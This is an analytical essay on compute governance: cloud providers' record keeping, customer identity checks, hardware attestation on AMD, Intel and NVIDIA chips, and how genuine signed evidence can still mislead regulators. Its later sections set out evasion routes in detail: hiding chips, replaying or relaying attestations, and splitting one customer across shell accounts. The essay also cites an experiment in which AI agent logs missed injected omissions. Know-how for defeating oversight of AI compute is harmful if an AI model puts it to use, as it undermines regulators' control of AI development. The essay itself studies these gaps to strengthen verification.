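Heim and colleagues argue that this position suits providers to four roles. As *record keepers*, they store data on who used how much computing power. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and declarations. If B has declared that it only serves finished models but its 6,000 chips start to behave like a training cluster, the provider can ask why. As *enforcers*, they can limit or cut off customers' access, as they already do for violations of their terms of service. As *securers*, they protect models and data from theft, though this role has less to do with reporting.

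Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a duty separate from the provider's four roles. They think that in many cases the provider should keep its records to itself unless it finds a violation or receives a legal demand. They would allow mandatory reports for cases such as very large training runs, but a monthly report on every tenant would go well beyond that.

Heim and colleagues model the cloud provider's role on that of banks, which governments require to identify their clients, keep records and act against illicit payments. Airlines have similar duties toward their passengers. Heim and colleagues expect the arrangement to reduce the burden on AI firms in two ways. One provider typically serves several AI firms, so the regulator can work through a small number of companies. The provider can also sort its customers by how much computing power they use, so most never have to deal with the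 regulator. They add that far fewer companies can host frontier AI development than can run a bank.

This is plausible for the training runs they had in mind, which use tens of thousands of accelerators. It is less convincing for the November rule, whose limit of about 750 H100s catches much smaller customers. A provider can't tell which of them have a Chinese parent until it has asked them all. The comparison with banks is also imperfect as a guide to evidence. When money moves from one bank to another, both banks record it. When C rents 700 chips, only C and the provider have a record, and both may prefer the number to stay low.

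*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes more detailed identity checks. A large customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors. It would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these answers against government registers, ask what the computing power is for and look into any subletting. It would also watch for warning signs, such as unclear funding or large amounts of data going to a country of concern.

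Much of this would help with Customer C. But the definition of a beneficial owner covers individuals, while the November rule covers headquarters and parent companies, so a provider would have to trace both.

The scheme would apply above a threshold of total operations, which the provider can estimate from the chip-hours on its invoices. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would have the provider cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and A's chips ran at full speed, the provider would receive the warnings on about day 48 and day 77. The limit in the November rule allows no such warning because it applies to the size of a cluster, and C could go from 700 chips to 760 with a single order.

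C could also keep its 700 chips and rent another 700 from a second provider. Each provider would then have complete and accurate records showing 700 chips. Egan and Heim expect a provider to notice when one company controls several of the provider's accounts, but two providers would have to compare their customers to find C, and US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim point to cryptographic methods that let two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. These methods would still miss C if it used a different shell company for each contract.

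Heim and colleagues have a good answer to this kind of splitting, but only for frontier training. If each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, and the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide its work among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies can supply that much capacity. But a restricted customer that wants 1,400 chips needs to split its order between only two providers.

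### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts its mechanisms by how soon governments could use them, and those that rely on the provider rank well. Billing records and similar data are deployable now, and so is workload classification if customers cooperate. Ansari rates identity checks and chip registers as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

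Workload attestation on accelerators is less developed. It would let a developer prove a claim about its work, for instance that a training run stayed below a limit or did not use a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model or the data. The paper classes this as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Today's evidence from an accelerator describes its firmware, and a proof about a training run would also have to cover the customer's program and combine attestations from hundreds or thousands of chips.

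Ansari sees scale as the central limitation and reports that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support workloads that span several GPUs. This claim may be out of date, because it comes from a 2025 report which also said that NVIDIA planned to add support in its next generation. In any case, even a perfect proof of what Customer C's chips had done would contain no information about the customer's parent company.

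The high rating for the provider's records also deserves some caution. The paper bases it on the work of Heim and colleagues and repeats their judgement that record keeping is "highly feasible", so the rating isn't independent support for their view. It also measures whether the systems exist and function, not whether the resulting reports would be true. Ansari notes that nobody has tested the accuracy and completeness of provider reporting under adversarial conditions.

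### Asking the provider and believing it

A regulator has excellent reasons to ask the provider for information, but these are not reasons to accept its answers, and the literature tends to conflate the two. Heim and colleagues, for example, assess how easily someone could falsify each kind of data that providers hold. They find that a customer could fake much of the information about its identity, but that billing data would be "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter. This is surely right about customers, but because the provider writes the invoices, it also matters how easily the provider could falsify them, and Heim and colleagues don't rate that.

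The same gap affects workload classification. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only its own software, from an operator, who controls the whole machine. A provider checking what C is doing can rely on readings that C cannot change. But a regulator checking what the provider is doing can use Rahman and Tajdari's method only if the hardware prevents the provider from tampering with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted workload. They instead identified workloads with a probe on the power cables of a single accelerator. To use this method, the regulator would need its own equipment inside the data centre.

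Chip evidence does limit what a provider can claim, but only in some respects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data centre operators could keep a register of workloads and account for enough of their chip-hours to show that no large training run took place. In a thirty-day month, the example fleet has 14.4 million chip-hours:

- Customer A: 8,640,000
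- Customer B: 4,320,000
- Customer C: 504,000
- the provider's spares and research team: 936,000

A regulator with a register of chips and signed evidence from all 20,000 could confirm the total, but not how the provider had divided it. If C had 800 chips and the provider listed 100 of them under B, the total would be the same and every signature would still be valid.

Customers dispute invoices that are too high, so billing has a check against overcounting but not undercounting. C would complain if the provider charged it for 800 chips when it had 700, but it would have no reason to complain if it had 800 and the regulator's copy of the invoice showed 700.

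Heim and colleagues recognise that providers need supervision too. They propose spot checks and perhaps licences, and warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners. The provider's own research team in the example is such a case, and it may have no contract or invoice for an auditor to inspect. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice that a provider was neglecting its duties. They have no technical answer, but suggest rewards for whistleblowers and substantial penalties. They note that American banks complied poorly with their own reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

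Ownership raises a different problem, because the provider can be honest about who owns Customer C and still be wrong. A government may know more about this than a neocloud does, since it has intelligence agencies and can ask other governments for company and tax records. But it can't easily find out elsewhere which chips an account used. It would therefore learn more from the provider's records than from a signed statement that C has no Chinese parent. These records would include the scheduler's assignments, the invoices, C's incorporation papers and the addresses from which C's staff logged in. A provider could falsify them too, but it would have to make them agree with each other and with whatever the government already knew.

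## How much control do cloud providers have over attestation on their own machines?

A cloud provider can't falsify a processor's signed report just by editing it, as it could with its own records, because the signing key stays inside the chip. But the provider starts the machine, installs much of its software and controls settings that affect what the processor signs and with which key.

The best evidence on how much control providers have comes from confidential virtual machines, which cloud companies sell to customers who would rather not have to trust the provider. These machines also matter to a regulator, because if NVIDIA's monitoring agent ran in one, with full measurement of its software, an altered agent would produce the wrong measurement. But this would work only if the provider couldn't interfere with the measuring.

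### Who the customer still has to trust

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD designed for a hypervisor that may be malicious. Such a hypervisor could read and write the host's memory, pause or copy a virtual machine, and control its devices. So the hypervisor never receives the key to a virtual machine's encrypted memory, and the processor detects tampering with that memory. A small separate processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report.

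The customer then has to trust its own software, AMD and whoever physically holds the machine, which is usually the cloud company. Asad and colleagues point out that, under this model, the customer trusts the company not to attack the chip physically but treats its hypervisor as hostile.

### What the three largest providers offer

Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined whether commercial services exclude the provider in this way. They studied five services from the three companies with the largest market shares, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Four were confidential virtual machines, three on AMD processors and one, from Google, on Intel's. The fifth was an Azure service that runs containers (packaged programs) inside AMD virtual machines. They left out AWS's Nitro Enclaves because AWS supplies both the cloud and the protection mechanism, so the provider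 can't be an untrusted party.

For each service, they asked which hardware key signs the evidence and whether a customer can be sure the evidence describes its own virtual machine. They also asked who measures what, and which companies the customer has to trust without being able to check.

A cloud provider's control over attestation depends largely on whether outsiders can reproduce a measurement. A hash of the firmware is useful only to someone who knows which hash to expect. If the source code is public, a customer can compile it and calculate the expected hash. Otherwise, the customer has to accept the expected value from the provider, and a match shows only that the machine runs what the provider says it should.

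None of the five services met the standard of requiring trust only in the hardware vendor. Every provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, though which parts differed by provider.

Microsoft had the most control over the attestation itself. Its AMD virtual machines contain a layer of software, called a paravisor, between the host and the customer's operating system. The operating system can't request a report from the processor. The paravisor requests one at start-up and stores it for the customer to read, so the customer can't send the processor a nonce, and the report may be as old as the last start-up.

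enclaive's *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, a vendor's field-by-field comparison of reports, does describe random data in Azure's reports, which would make them fresh. But Eisoldt and colleagues found that the field contains a hash of Azure's own configuration data. A 32-byte hash would fill half of the 64-byte field, which is also the share that enclaive describes as random, so enclaive may have mistaken one for the other. In either case, the customer doesn't choose the contents.

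Microsoft also offers a verification service, Microsoft Azure Attestation, which checks the stored report and issues a signed result. The service runs in a protected area of an Intel processor and can prove which program it is running, but outsiders can compare that program's hash only with a value from Microsoft. Customers can use another verifier, but they would still depend on the paravisor and the virtual firmware (the first code a virtual machine runs), both of which were closed source at the time of the study. The container service gives some containers direct access to the processor's reports, but closed-source Microsoft software enforces the customer's rules about which programs may run.

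On AWS, the customer can get a report directly from the processor, using its own nonce, and can reproduce the firmware hash because AWS publishes the firmware's source code. But the hash covers only the firmware. A closed-source AWS tool modifies the operating system image before launch, and the customer can't download the modified image to see what changed.

Google also let customers obtain fresh reports from the processor, but Google's firmware was closed-source, so customers had to compare the firmware's hash with Google's reference values. On AMD processors, the report contained no measurement of the operating system. Intel processors have extra registers for measurements of later stages of start-up, including the operating system and its applications, but Google's firmware records those measurements.

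An earlier comparison by Scopelliti and colleagues sorted the same three companies' AMD services by levels of attestation. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) uses four such levels, running from the physical platform through the firmware to the virtual machine and, ideally, the programs inside it. A verifier that doesn't trust the provider has to check every level. In Google's Intel service, for example, a correct measurement of the operating system is only as trustworthy as the firmware that recorded it.

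Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, this makes the services "superfluous". That seems too harsh, since they found opportunities for interference but no evidence that any provider had used them. A published hash of closed firmware also has some value. If a provider secretly changed the firmware on one server, the hash there would be different, and the provider would have to endorse a second hash to hide the change. Unlike most customers, a regulator may be able to order the provider to hand over the source code, which the regulator could then compile. This would help with Google's firmware and Microsoft's paravisor, but much less with AWS's operating system image, because the processor's report contains no measurement of that image to compare with the compiled code.

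### Virtual TPMs

Providers do offer a way to measure the operating system. A TPM is a security chip that records what a machine loads as it starts. It has registers that software can't overwrite. Each new measurement is combined with the old value:

new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

A program that starts later can therefore add to the record but can't remove itself from it. Virtual machines on the same server can't safely share one physical TPM, so the provider gives each one a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip.

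A virtual TPM is weaker than a real one in several respects. Eisoldt and colleagues note that a real TPM keeps its permanent data in tamper-resistant memory, while a virtual one typically keeps it in a file on the host. The file is often encrypted, but encryption alone doesn't stop someone from replacing the file with an older version. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds that a compromised host can undermine the separation between virtual TPMs.

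Where the program runs also matters. AWS's NitroTPM runs outside the confidential virtual machine and is managed by the hypervisor. Eisoldt and colleagues found no documentation of how Google's works and assumed that it also runs outside. Microsoft's runs inside, where the processor's encryption protects it, but it is part of Microsoft's paravisor, and Microsoft issues the certificate for its signing key. So a customer or regulator that wants to know which operating system started has to trust either the provider's hypervisor or software that the provider wrote.

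### A key for the chip or a key for the provider

AMD's processors can sign reports with either of two keys. The chip-specific key, which AMD calls VCEK, is derived from secrets unique to the chip and from its firmware versions. According to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, AMD issues each VCEK a certificate that refers to one physical processor. Anyone who checks the signature therefore learns which processor made it.

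The provider-specific key, or VLEK, comes from a secret seed that AMD keeps for each enrolled cloud company. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how a machine gets one:

1. The provider sends AMD's key service the processor's chip identifier and firmware version.
2. The service derives the key material from the provider's seed and that version.
3. The service encrypts the result with a key that depends on a secret in that one processor.
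4. The provider loads the encrypted result onto the machine.

The processor can then sign with the provider-specific key instead of its own. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the key's certificate contains the provider's identifier, the processor model and the firmware versions, but no chip identifier. All of a provider's processors of the same model and firmware version therefore sign with the same key. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* lists Ohio and Ireland as the regions where customers can use SEV-SNP on shared servers. Unless AWS enrolled the two regions separately, the signature wouldn't reveal whether a report came from Ohio or Ireland.

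The report has a separate field for the chip identifier, but the provider can set this to zero. enclaive found that AWS does so and signs with the provider-specific key, while Azure and Google use the chip-specific key and leave the identifier visible. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, a virtual machine can ask for either key. But AMD's specification lets the hypervisor forbid the chip-specific key when it launches the virtual machine, so the provider has the final say. (Intel's reports contain an identifier unique to the processor, according to Rezabek and colleagues.)

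The provider-specific key is often good enough for a customer, who mainly wants to know that it is on a genuine AMD processor at AWS. A regulator that counts chips also needs to tell one processor from another. Suppose the example fleet's 2,500 servers each have one AMD processor, and the provider has secretly shipped 50 of the servers, with their 400 accelerators, to another country. The regulator sends a nonce to every server and expects 2,500 reports. The provider starts 50 extra virtual machines on the remaining 2,450 servers. AMD's firmware gives each virtual machine its own report identifier, so the regulator receives 2,500 different reports, all with valid signatures and correct nonces. With chip-specific keys, the regulator would find that 50 reports came from processors it had already counted and that 50 registered processors were missing.

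The same problem arises when the provider reports each customer's share of the fleet. Customer C uses 88 servers, one of them shared. If the provider submits 88 reports for C, the regulator can't tell whether they came from 88 servers or from one. It also can't tell whether the same servers produced Customer B's reports an hour earlier.

Under AMD's specification, AMD maintains the seed used to derive the provider-specific key, and the provider handles only an encrypted result. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, instead defines the key as derived from a secret "shared between AMD and a Cloud Service Provider". A provider that knew this secret could sign reports for processors that don't exist, but AMD's specification doesn't support that reading.

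Whether a report loses the chip's identity depends partly on settings. The signing key and the chip identifier are separate settings in the specification, so a regulator could allow the provider-specific key on condition that the identifier stays visible. The regulator's verifier would need to read the identifier, because verifiers that follow the IETF draft group reports signed with this key by provider. This would still be weaker than a chip-specific key. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors. An attacker who did this to one processor could forge that processor's reports. If the attacker also recovered the provider-specific key from it, the forged reports could contain any chip identifier in the fleet.

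AMD might be able to help the regulator count a provider's processors. Every request for a provider-specific key includes a chip identifier, so AMD could keep a list of the processors that received a key. The list would show how many processors had keys from a given provider, but not how many the provider was still running or where.

The provider can also request a report on a customer's virtual machine without the customer's involvement. AMD added this function to its specification in October 2024. It could be convenient for a provider that has to report on thousands of tenants, but the firmware fills the nonce field with zeroes when the request comes from the host. The regulator would know that the processor had signed the report, but not when. To prove that the report is recent, software inside the virtual machine has to pass the regulator's nonce to the processor, which requires some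 cooperation from the customer.

The services compare like this:

| Service | Customer can get a fresh report from the processor | Provider's software that the customer had to trust | Processor identity in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines (AMD) | No, only a stored copy | Paravisor and firmware | Chip-specific key |
| Azure containers (AMD) | Yes | Virtual machine around the containers | Chip-specific key |
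| AWS virtual machines (AMD) | Yes | Modified operating system image | Provider-specific key on shared servers |
| Google virtual machines (AMD) | Yes | Firmware | Chip-specific key |
| Google virtual machines (Intel) | Yes | Firmware | Processor identifier |

### Why providers keep control, and what has changed

Some of this control makes it easier to run a large fleet. A provider has to clear the virtual machines off a server before repairing it, and would like to move them elsewhere while they keep running (live migration). Rezabek and colleagues explain that the paravisor makes live migration possible for confidential virtual machines and supplies virtual drivers, which connect the customer's operating system to the provider's hardware.

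The provider-specific key also helps when a virtual machine moves between servers. A virtual machine can ask the processor for a key derived from the signing key and use it, for instance, to encrypt stored data. If the signing key is provider-specific, the virtual machine can recreate the derived key on another server, which it couldn't do if the signing key were specific to one chip.

These benefits are real, but they explain why the paravisor and the shared key exist better than they explain why the source code is closed. Providers also don't always use the convenience they gain. enclaive found that none of the three used AMD's migration agent, which AMD designed to move confidential virtual machines. AWS gives customers who use SEV-SNP on shared servers 14 days' notice of maintenance, and the customers then have to stop or restart their virtual machines themselves.

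Eisoldt and colleagues suggest other possible reasons why providers keep control, without attributing them to the providers. Many customers can't write their own virtual firmware or lack the resources to. Others use confidential computing to protect data from business partners in a joint project, and regard the cloud company as neutral. Providers may also face legal demands for customers' data, for example under the US CLOUD Act. Governments may therefore be part of the reason providers keep control, even though that control makes signed evidence less useful to a government that wants to check the provider.

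Other public bodies have tried to limit providers' control. Gematik, a German certification body, requires confidential computing in several health systems, where providers must be technically unable to profile users. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, national cybersecurity agencies have recommended open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols for confidential virtual machines.

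Providers have moved some way towards this since the study. When Eisoldt and colleagues wrote, Microsoft was developing an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, but hadn't yet put it into its services. By October 2025, Rezabek and colleagues described Azure's closed paravisor as the one "before OpenHCL". Customers also need to be able to compile the published code into exactly the program that Microsoft runs. Otherwise the hashes won't match, and customers still have to take Microsoft's word for the expected value.

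AWS now offers the chip-specific key on its Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer, but customers on shared servers still get the provider-specific key. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* explains how Dedicated Host customers can fetch the certificate for their own processor from AMD. This considerably helps anyone who wants to count processors, but AWS's list of supported machines includes only general-purpose, compute-optimised and memory-optimised types, with none from a category for AI accelerators.

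### Accelerators and whole machines

Eisoldt and colleagues studied processors and virtual machines, so their results don't show how much control providers have over an accelerator's own evidence. An H100's attestation key is better for a regulator than that of an AMD processor at AWS. Gu and colleagues' reconstruction showed that an H100 derives this key from a secret in its own fuses, so the key is similar to AMD's chip-specific key. The provider in the example therefore couldn't use one H100 to produce attestations for two, though it could do this with processors that share a key.

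This feature of signed evidence could change. AMD introduced the provider-specific key in a November 2022 revision of its firmware specification, and an accelerator maker could do the same for large customers that want more flexibility. A regulator that relies on counting would have to insist that each accelerator keep its own key or visible identifier.

The findings about the surrounding software apply more directly. A program on the server must request the accelerator's report and pass it on, and that program may run in a virtual machine that uses the provider's firmware, paravisor or virtual TPM. A provider that controls those components could make an altered program look like the published one.

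AWS already offers attestation that depends on software it runs itself, the NitroTPM. In September 2025, AWS (2025) announced that customers could use the NitroTPM and specially built machine images to verify the software on their virtual machines, including those with AI chips and GPUs. This fills much of the gap that Eisoldt and colleagues found in AWS's measurements of the operating system. However, they had excluded the NitroTPM from their analysis because AWS runs it, which made it incompatible with an untrusted provider. AWS presents the service as a way for customers to confirm that even the customers' own administrators cannot access a machine. It serves that purpose well, but a regulator checking AWS would be relying on AWS's own root of trust.

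Large AI customers often rent whole servers, which avoids some of these problems. Customer A's 12,000 accelerators fill 1,500 servers, so it doesn't need to share any. On something like a Dedicated Host, A would have the server to itself, but the provider's hypervisor would still run underneath. On a bare-metal server, A would install its own hypervisor or none, and the provider would not supply a paravisor. Rezabek and colleagues tested a bare-metal arrangement on Google's Intel servers, as part of a proposal to tie evidence to a known data centre. The bare-metal version included a check on the hypervisor's integrity, which their version for ordinary confidential virtual machines lacked.

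This mostly benefits Customer A, which no longer has to trust as much of the provider's software. It helps a regulator less, because A would now control the software that collects the evidence. If A wanted to understate its use of the chips, it could alter the reporting agent, just as a provider could on a shared server.

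## How could a provider mislead a regulator when the evidence is genuine?

A provider can send a regulator a false report even if every accelerator signs with its own key and nobody tampers with the reporting agent. The provider writes the entries that no chip signs, such as a customer's name, and chooses which evidence to include and how to describe it.

Suppose the regulator does its own checking. It confirms that each signature traces back to the chip maker, that the nonce matches, and that the measurements match the reference values. These checks stop some kinds of misreporting and have no effect on others:

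| What the provider does | Checks that still pass | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a record that no chip signed, such as an invoice | All checks on the chips' evidence | The record |
| Leaves out chips or periods | All checks on the evidence it sends | The claim to cover the whole fleet |
| Files evidence under the wrong customer (misattribution) | All | The customer or purpose |
| Replays old evidence | Signature and measurements, and the nonce if the provider chose it | The date |
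| Relays evidence from another machine | All, including the nonce | Which machine is doing the work |
| Summarises in a way that hides what matters | All, if it attaches the evidence | Perhaps nothing, though the regulator draws the wrong conclusion |

### Altered, replayed and relayed evidence

A provider can't edit a chip's signed report without being detected, so a dishonest provider would falsify the records it writes itself. It can sign these records too and link their entries with hashes so that any later edit is detectable, but this doesn't stop it from writing a false entry in the first place.

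*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on this weakness that used logs of AI agents, not chips. When the software running an agent kept a hash-linked log about itself, the links flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers had injected, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, because the links only connect the entries that the software writes.

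A regulator can use a nonce to detect replayed evidence if it chose the number itself. But when reports pass through a provider, the provider's own software may have sent the challenge. A matching nonce then proves only that the chip answered that challenge, and the regulator has to rely on the provider for the date. If the chips ran altered firmware in March, the provider could submit reports from February with a March date.

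A relayed answer is fresh, so a nonce doesn't help. Suppose the regulator challenges a server that it believes is working for Customer C. The server passes the challenge to an idle machine elsewhere and returns that machine's answer. The regulator concludes that C's work is running on a registered chip with sound firmware, when it is running on something else. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek and colleagues call this a proxy attack, and trace it to the fact that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Because each H100 has its own key, the provider needs a spare genuine chip for every chip it wants to cover. (Rezabek and colleagues also cite attacks that extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, some with equipment costing under $1,000, but a report signed with a stolen key would be a forgery.)

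The proposed remedy is to tie the evidence to a known data centre. This depends on the assumption that the company running the data centre will act honestly, because the harm to its reputation from attacking its own machines would outweigh any gain. That assumption is reasonable for a bank renting servers, but much less so for a regulator trying to find out whether the company is acting honestly.

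Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that attestation doesn't reveal who operates a machine. They suggest that each provider publish a list of its processors' identifiers, so that outsiders can check the identifier in a report against it. The list would confirm that a processor belongs to the provider, but outsiders couldn't use it to detect processors the provider had left off.

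### True figures that mislead

A provider can also mislead with a summary in which every figure is correct. Suppose it reports the average number of chips each customer used in a month. Customer C has 700 chips for 25 days and 900 for the other five:

(25 × 700 + 5 × 900) ÷ 30 ≈ 733 chips

The average is below the November rule's limit of about 750 H100s, although C was well over it for five days. A regulator with daily figures would see the excess.

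Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both how much computation a customer uses and how fast the customer computes, because a developer could train part of a model with one provider and continue with another. Each provider would report a total below the threshold, but the size of the cluster would show that the customer was computing fast enough to cross it.

Categories can be misleading too. If Customer B's 6,000 chips appear under "inference", a regulator may assume that they are serving the public, when they may instead be generating text to train the developer's next model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that generating such text may become a growing part of training, which makes a simple division between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules it considers.

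### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, distinguishes whether a state's declaration is correct from whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* builds its framework for AI on this distinction. Signatures help a great deal in showing that a declaration is correct, but very little in showing that it is complete.

Suppose two providers send identical reports on 18,000 chips, but one owns exactly 18,000 while the other owns 20,000 and has left out 2,000. Every signature, hash and timestamp is the same in both reports, so the regulator cannot tell from a report which provider sent it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a similar short proof for agent logs, showing that when a forbidden action is left out, the remaining entries are unchanged and all still verify.

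The same paper points out that a violation is easier to prove than compliance, which favours the regulator. A single signed record can prove a violation if the regulator also has a complete list of what was allowed. For example, if every chip must run approved firmware, one genuine report of any other firmware proves a breach, but even a million reports of approved firmware can't prove that there was no breach elsewhere.

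Ordinary logging tools solve part of the problem. According to *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026), some existing internet standards can number and sign log messages, so a receiver can tell when some go missing in transit. Other standards can prove that an entry is in a log and that entries have only been added since. But none of these standards specifies which records should exist, so the regulator has to set that rule itself.

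The regulator could require one report per registered chip per day. A provider with 20,000 registered chips would then owe 1.8 million reports over 90 days. If the provider left out 2,000 chips, the regulator would receive 1.62 million reports and know that 180,000 were missing. Without the rule, the regulator would receive the same 1.62 million valid reports and have no reason to expect more.

If the rule requires only one passing report per chip each month, the provider can discard failed reports and submit the first one that passes. Each submitted report would be genuine, but the regulator would not learn that a chip had run altered firmware for three weeks.

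A regulator that queries an archive instead of receiving everything can also get genuine but incomplete evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a log operator that returns ten receipts when twenty exist. All ten pass every check. The operator may be hiding the others, or its search index may have missed them.

Future chips might make some omissions visible. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could sign certificates stating how many hours they have been active. If the figure were a running total, an omitted week of work would appear as a jump in the next reading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that chips keep a secure count of the certificates they have produced, so that nobody could delete one unnoticed. Both ideas need the chip to report again, so neither would reveal a chip that never reports.

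A regulator could also look for gaps in a provider's reports by comparing the reported work with the total capacity of the provider's fleet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI hardware. This processor would confirm when chips were idle or offline, so that the comparison could account for that time.

The computation an operator declares may not match what its chips performed, even if the operator is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. That discrepancy is much larger than the one that 2,000 hidden chips would cause in a fleet of 20,000. Comparing the two totals also assumes that the regulator knows about every data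 centre.

### Two thousand missing chips

Suppose the provider leaves 2,000 of its 20,000 accelerators out of its reports for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At H100 speed and 40% utilisation, they perform:

2,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 2,000 hidden chips would perform about 60% of that number in 90 days and reach the threshold after about 145 days. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the revoked executive order. The hidden chips alone would take almost four years to reach that threshold.

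This conclusion depends on 16-bit arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts an H100's peak at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit numbers. A developer that could train at that precision and keep the chips equally busy would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, above the European threshold.

The hidden chips would also be more useful when added to a declared cluster. Suppose Customer A trains one model on its 12,000 declared chips and the 2,000 hidden ones. Together they reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 207 days. The declared chips perform only 8.6 × 10^25 of those operations, so the regulator would see a large training run below the threshold.

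Under the November export rule, 2,000 chips amount to 32 million TPP, against a limit of 12 million, so a restricted customer with access to all of them would be over the limit from the first day. The same omission could therefore be harmless under a law about training but a serious breach of a rule about access.

Because the provider has registered all 20,000 chips, the regulator would notice that 2,000 weren't reporting, though it wouldn't know why. If the provider had never registered those 2,000, the regulator wouldn't know they were missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared use of a known cluster and the existence of an unknown cluster as separate problems that need separate checks. It also warns that small violations of each kind can add up to a large one. For example, a provider might keep 1,000 registered chips from reporting and never register another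 1,000. The paper suggests lower thresholds for each check, perhaps half the overall limit, to allow for such combinations.

### One customer under three names

Misattribution can survive even a perfect count of chips. Suppose a law requires providers to report any customer with more than 1,000 chips. Customer B gives up 1,500 of its chips, and a new customer, D, rents them. The provider's records show three customers with 500 chips each:

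- Strait Analytics: 500
- Pinang Compute: 500
- Meranti Labs: 500

All 1,500 chips send fresh evidence with valid signatures and correct measurements. All 20,000 chips and their hours are accounted for. The provider names A and B as its only customers above the threshold, but D is also above it.

Banks call this practice structuring. Heim and colleagues describe how criminals divide one large payment into several small ones to avoid the reports that banks automatically send to regulators. A customer that divides its chips among accounts under different names loses very little, because it can still use all 1,500. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

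Whether the report is false also depends on how the law defines a customer. If a customer is an account, the report is true, but the threshold is nearly useless. If a customer is a company and its parents and subsidiaries, somebody has to find out who owns the three firms.

The November rule, as National Law Review describes it, takes the broader approach and looks at a company's ultimate parent. If D's parent is in Shenzhen, the 1,500 chips under its three names count together as 24 million TPP, twice the limit. But the supplier who has to apply the rule would see three apparently unrelated companies with 8 million TPP each. If the names also hide the Chinese parent, the supplier would see no restricted customer.

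### Deceit, collusion and error

Neither example establishes that the provider lied. The same reports could reach the regulator for quite different reasons:

| Explanation | 2,000 silent chips | 1,500 chips under three names |
|---|---|---|
| The provider deceives alone | Its own research team is using them | It splits D's entry to keep a valued customer out of the report, without telling D |
| The provider and a customer collude | The customer rents them off the books | They agree on the three names |
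| The customer deceives the provider | A customer that runs its own software has stopped the agent | D opened the accounts through shell companies |
| Honest error | The chips are awaiting repair, or the agent has crashed | Three subsidiaries opened accounts, and nobody connected them |

When the report arrives, the regulator cannot tell the explanations in a column apart. Any differences would emerge only once the regulator starts asking questions.

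If the provider acted alone in splitting D's entry, D can expose the split. D's invoice would show 1,500 chips under one name, and D has no particular reason to hide it. A regulator that knew D existed would catch the split fairly easily by asking customers to confirm their entries. It would have more trouble with the research team, because the only witnesses work for the provider.

Collusion removes that check, because the customer confirms what the provider reported and the two parties prepare matching invoices, contracts and access logs. The regulator would need evidence that neither party controls, such as a whistleblower's account or a measurement of the building's power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a small share of computing could disappear within the margin of error of power sensors, so power readings could miss small numbers of chips. They also wouldn't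 help with the three names, since D's chips draw the same power under any name.

If a customer fooled a provider, the provider should be willing to open its files, which may contain clues it missed, such as three companies that log in from the same office or pay from the same bank account. But a provider that colluded would also claim to have been fooled, and it could produce the same incorporation papers as evidence. The two cases differ in what the provider knew, which may not appear in any record.

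Honest errors tend to leave different evidence than deception does. Chips that were awaiting repair return to service, and the provider can show work orders and replacement parts. Honest mistakes about customers should also go in both directions, since a billing system that confuses accounts will sometimes combine two unrelated companies and make a customer look too large. If every mistake makes customers look smaller, the regulator has reason to be suspicious, though it would need many reports to see the pattern.

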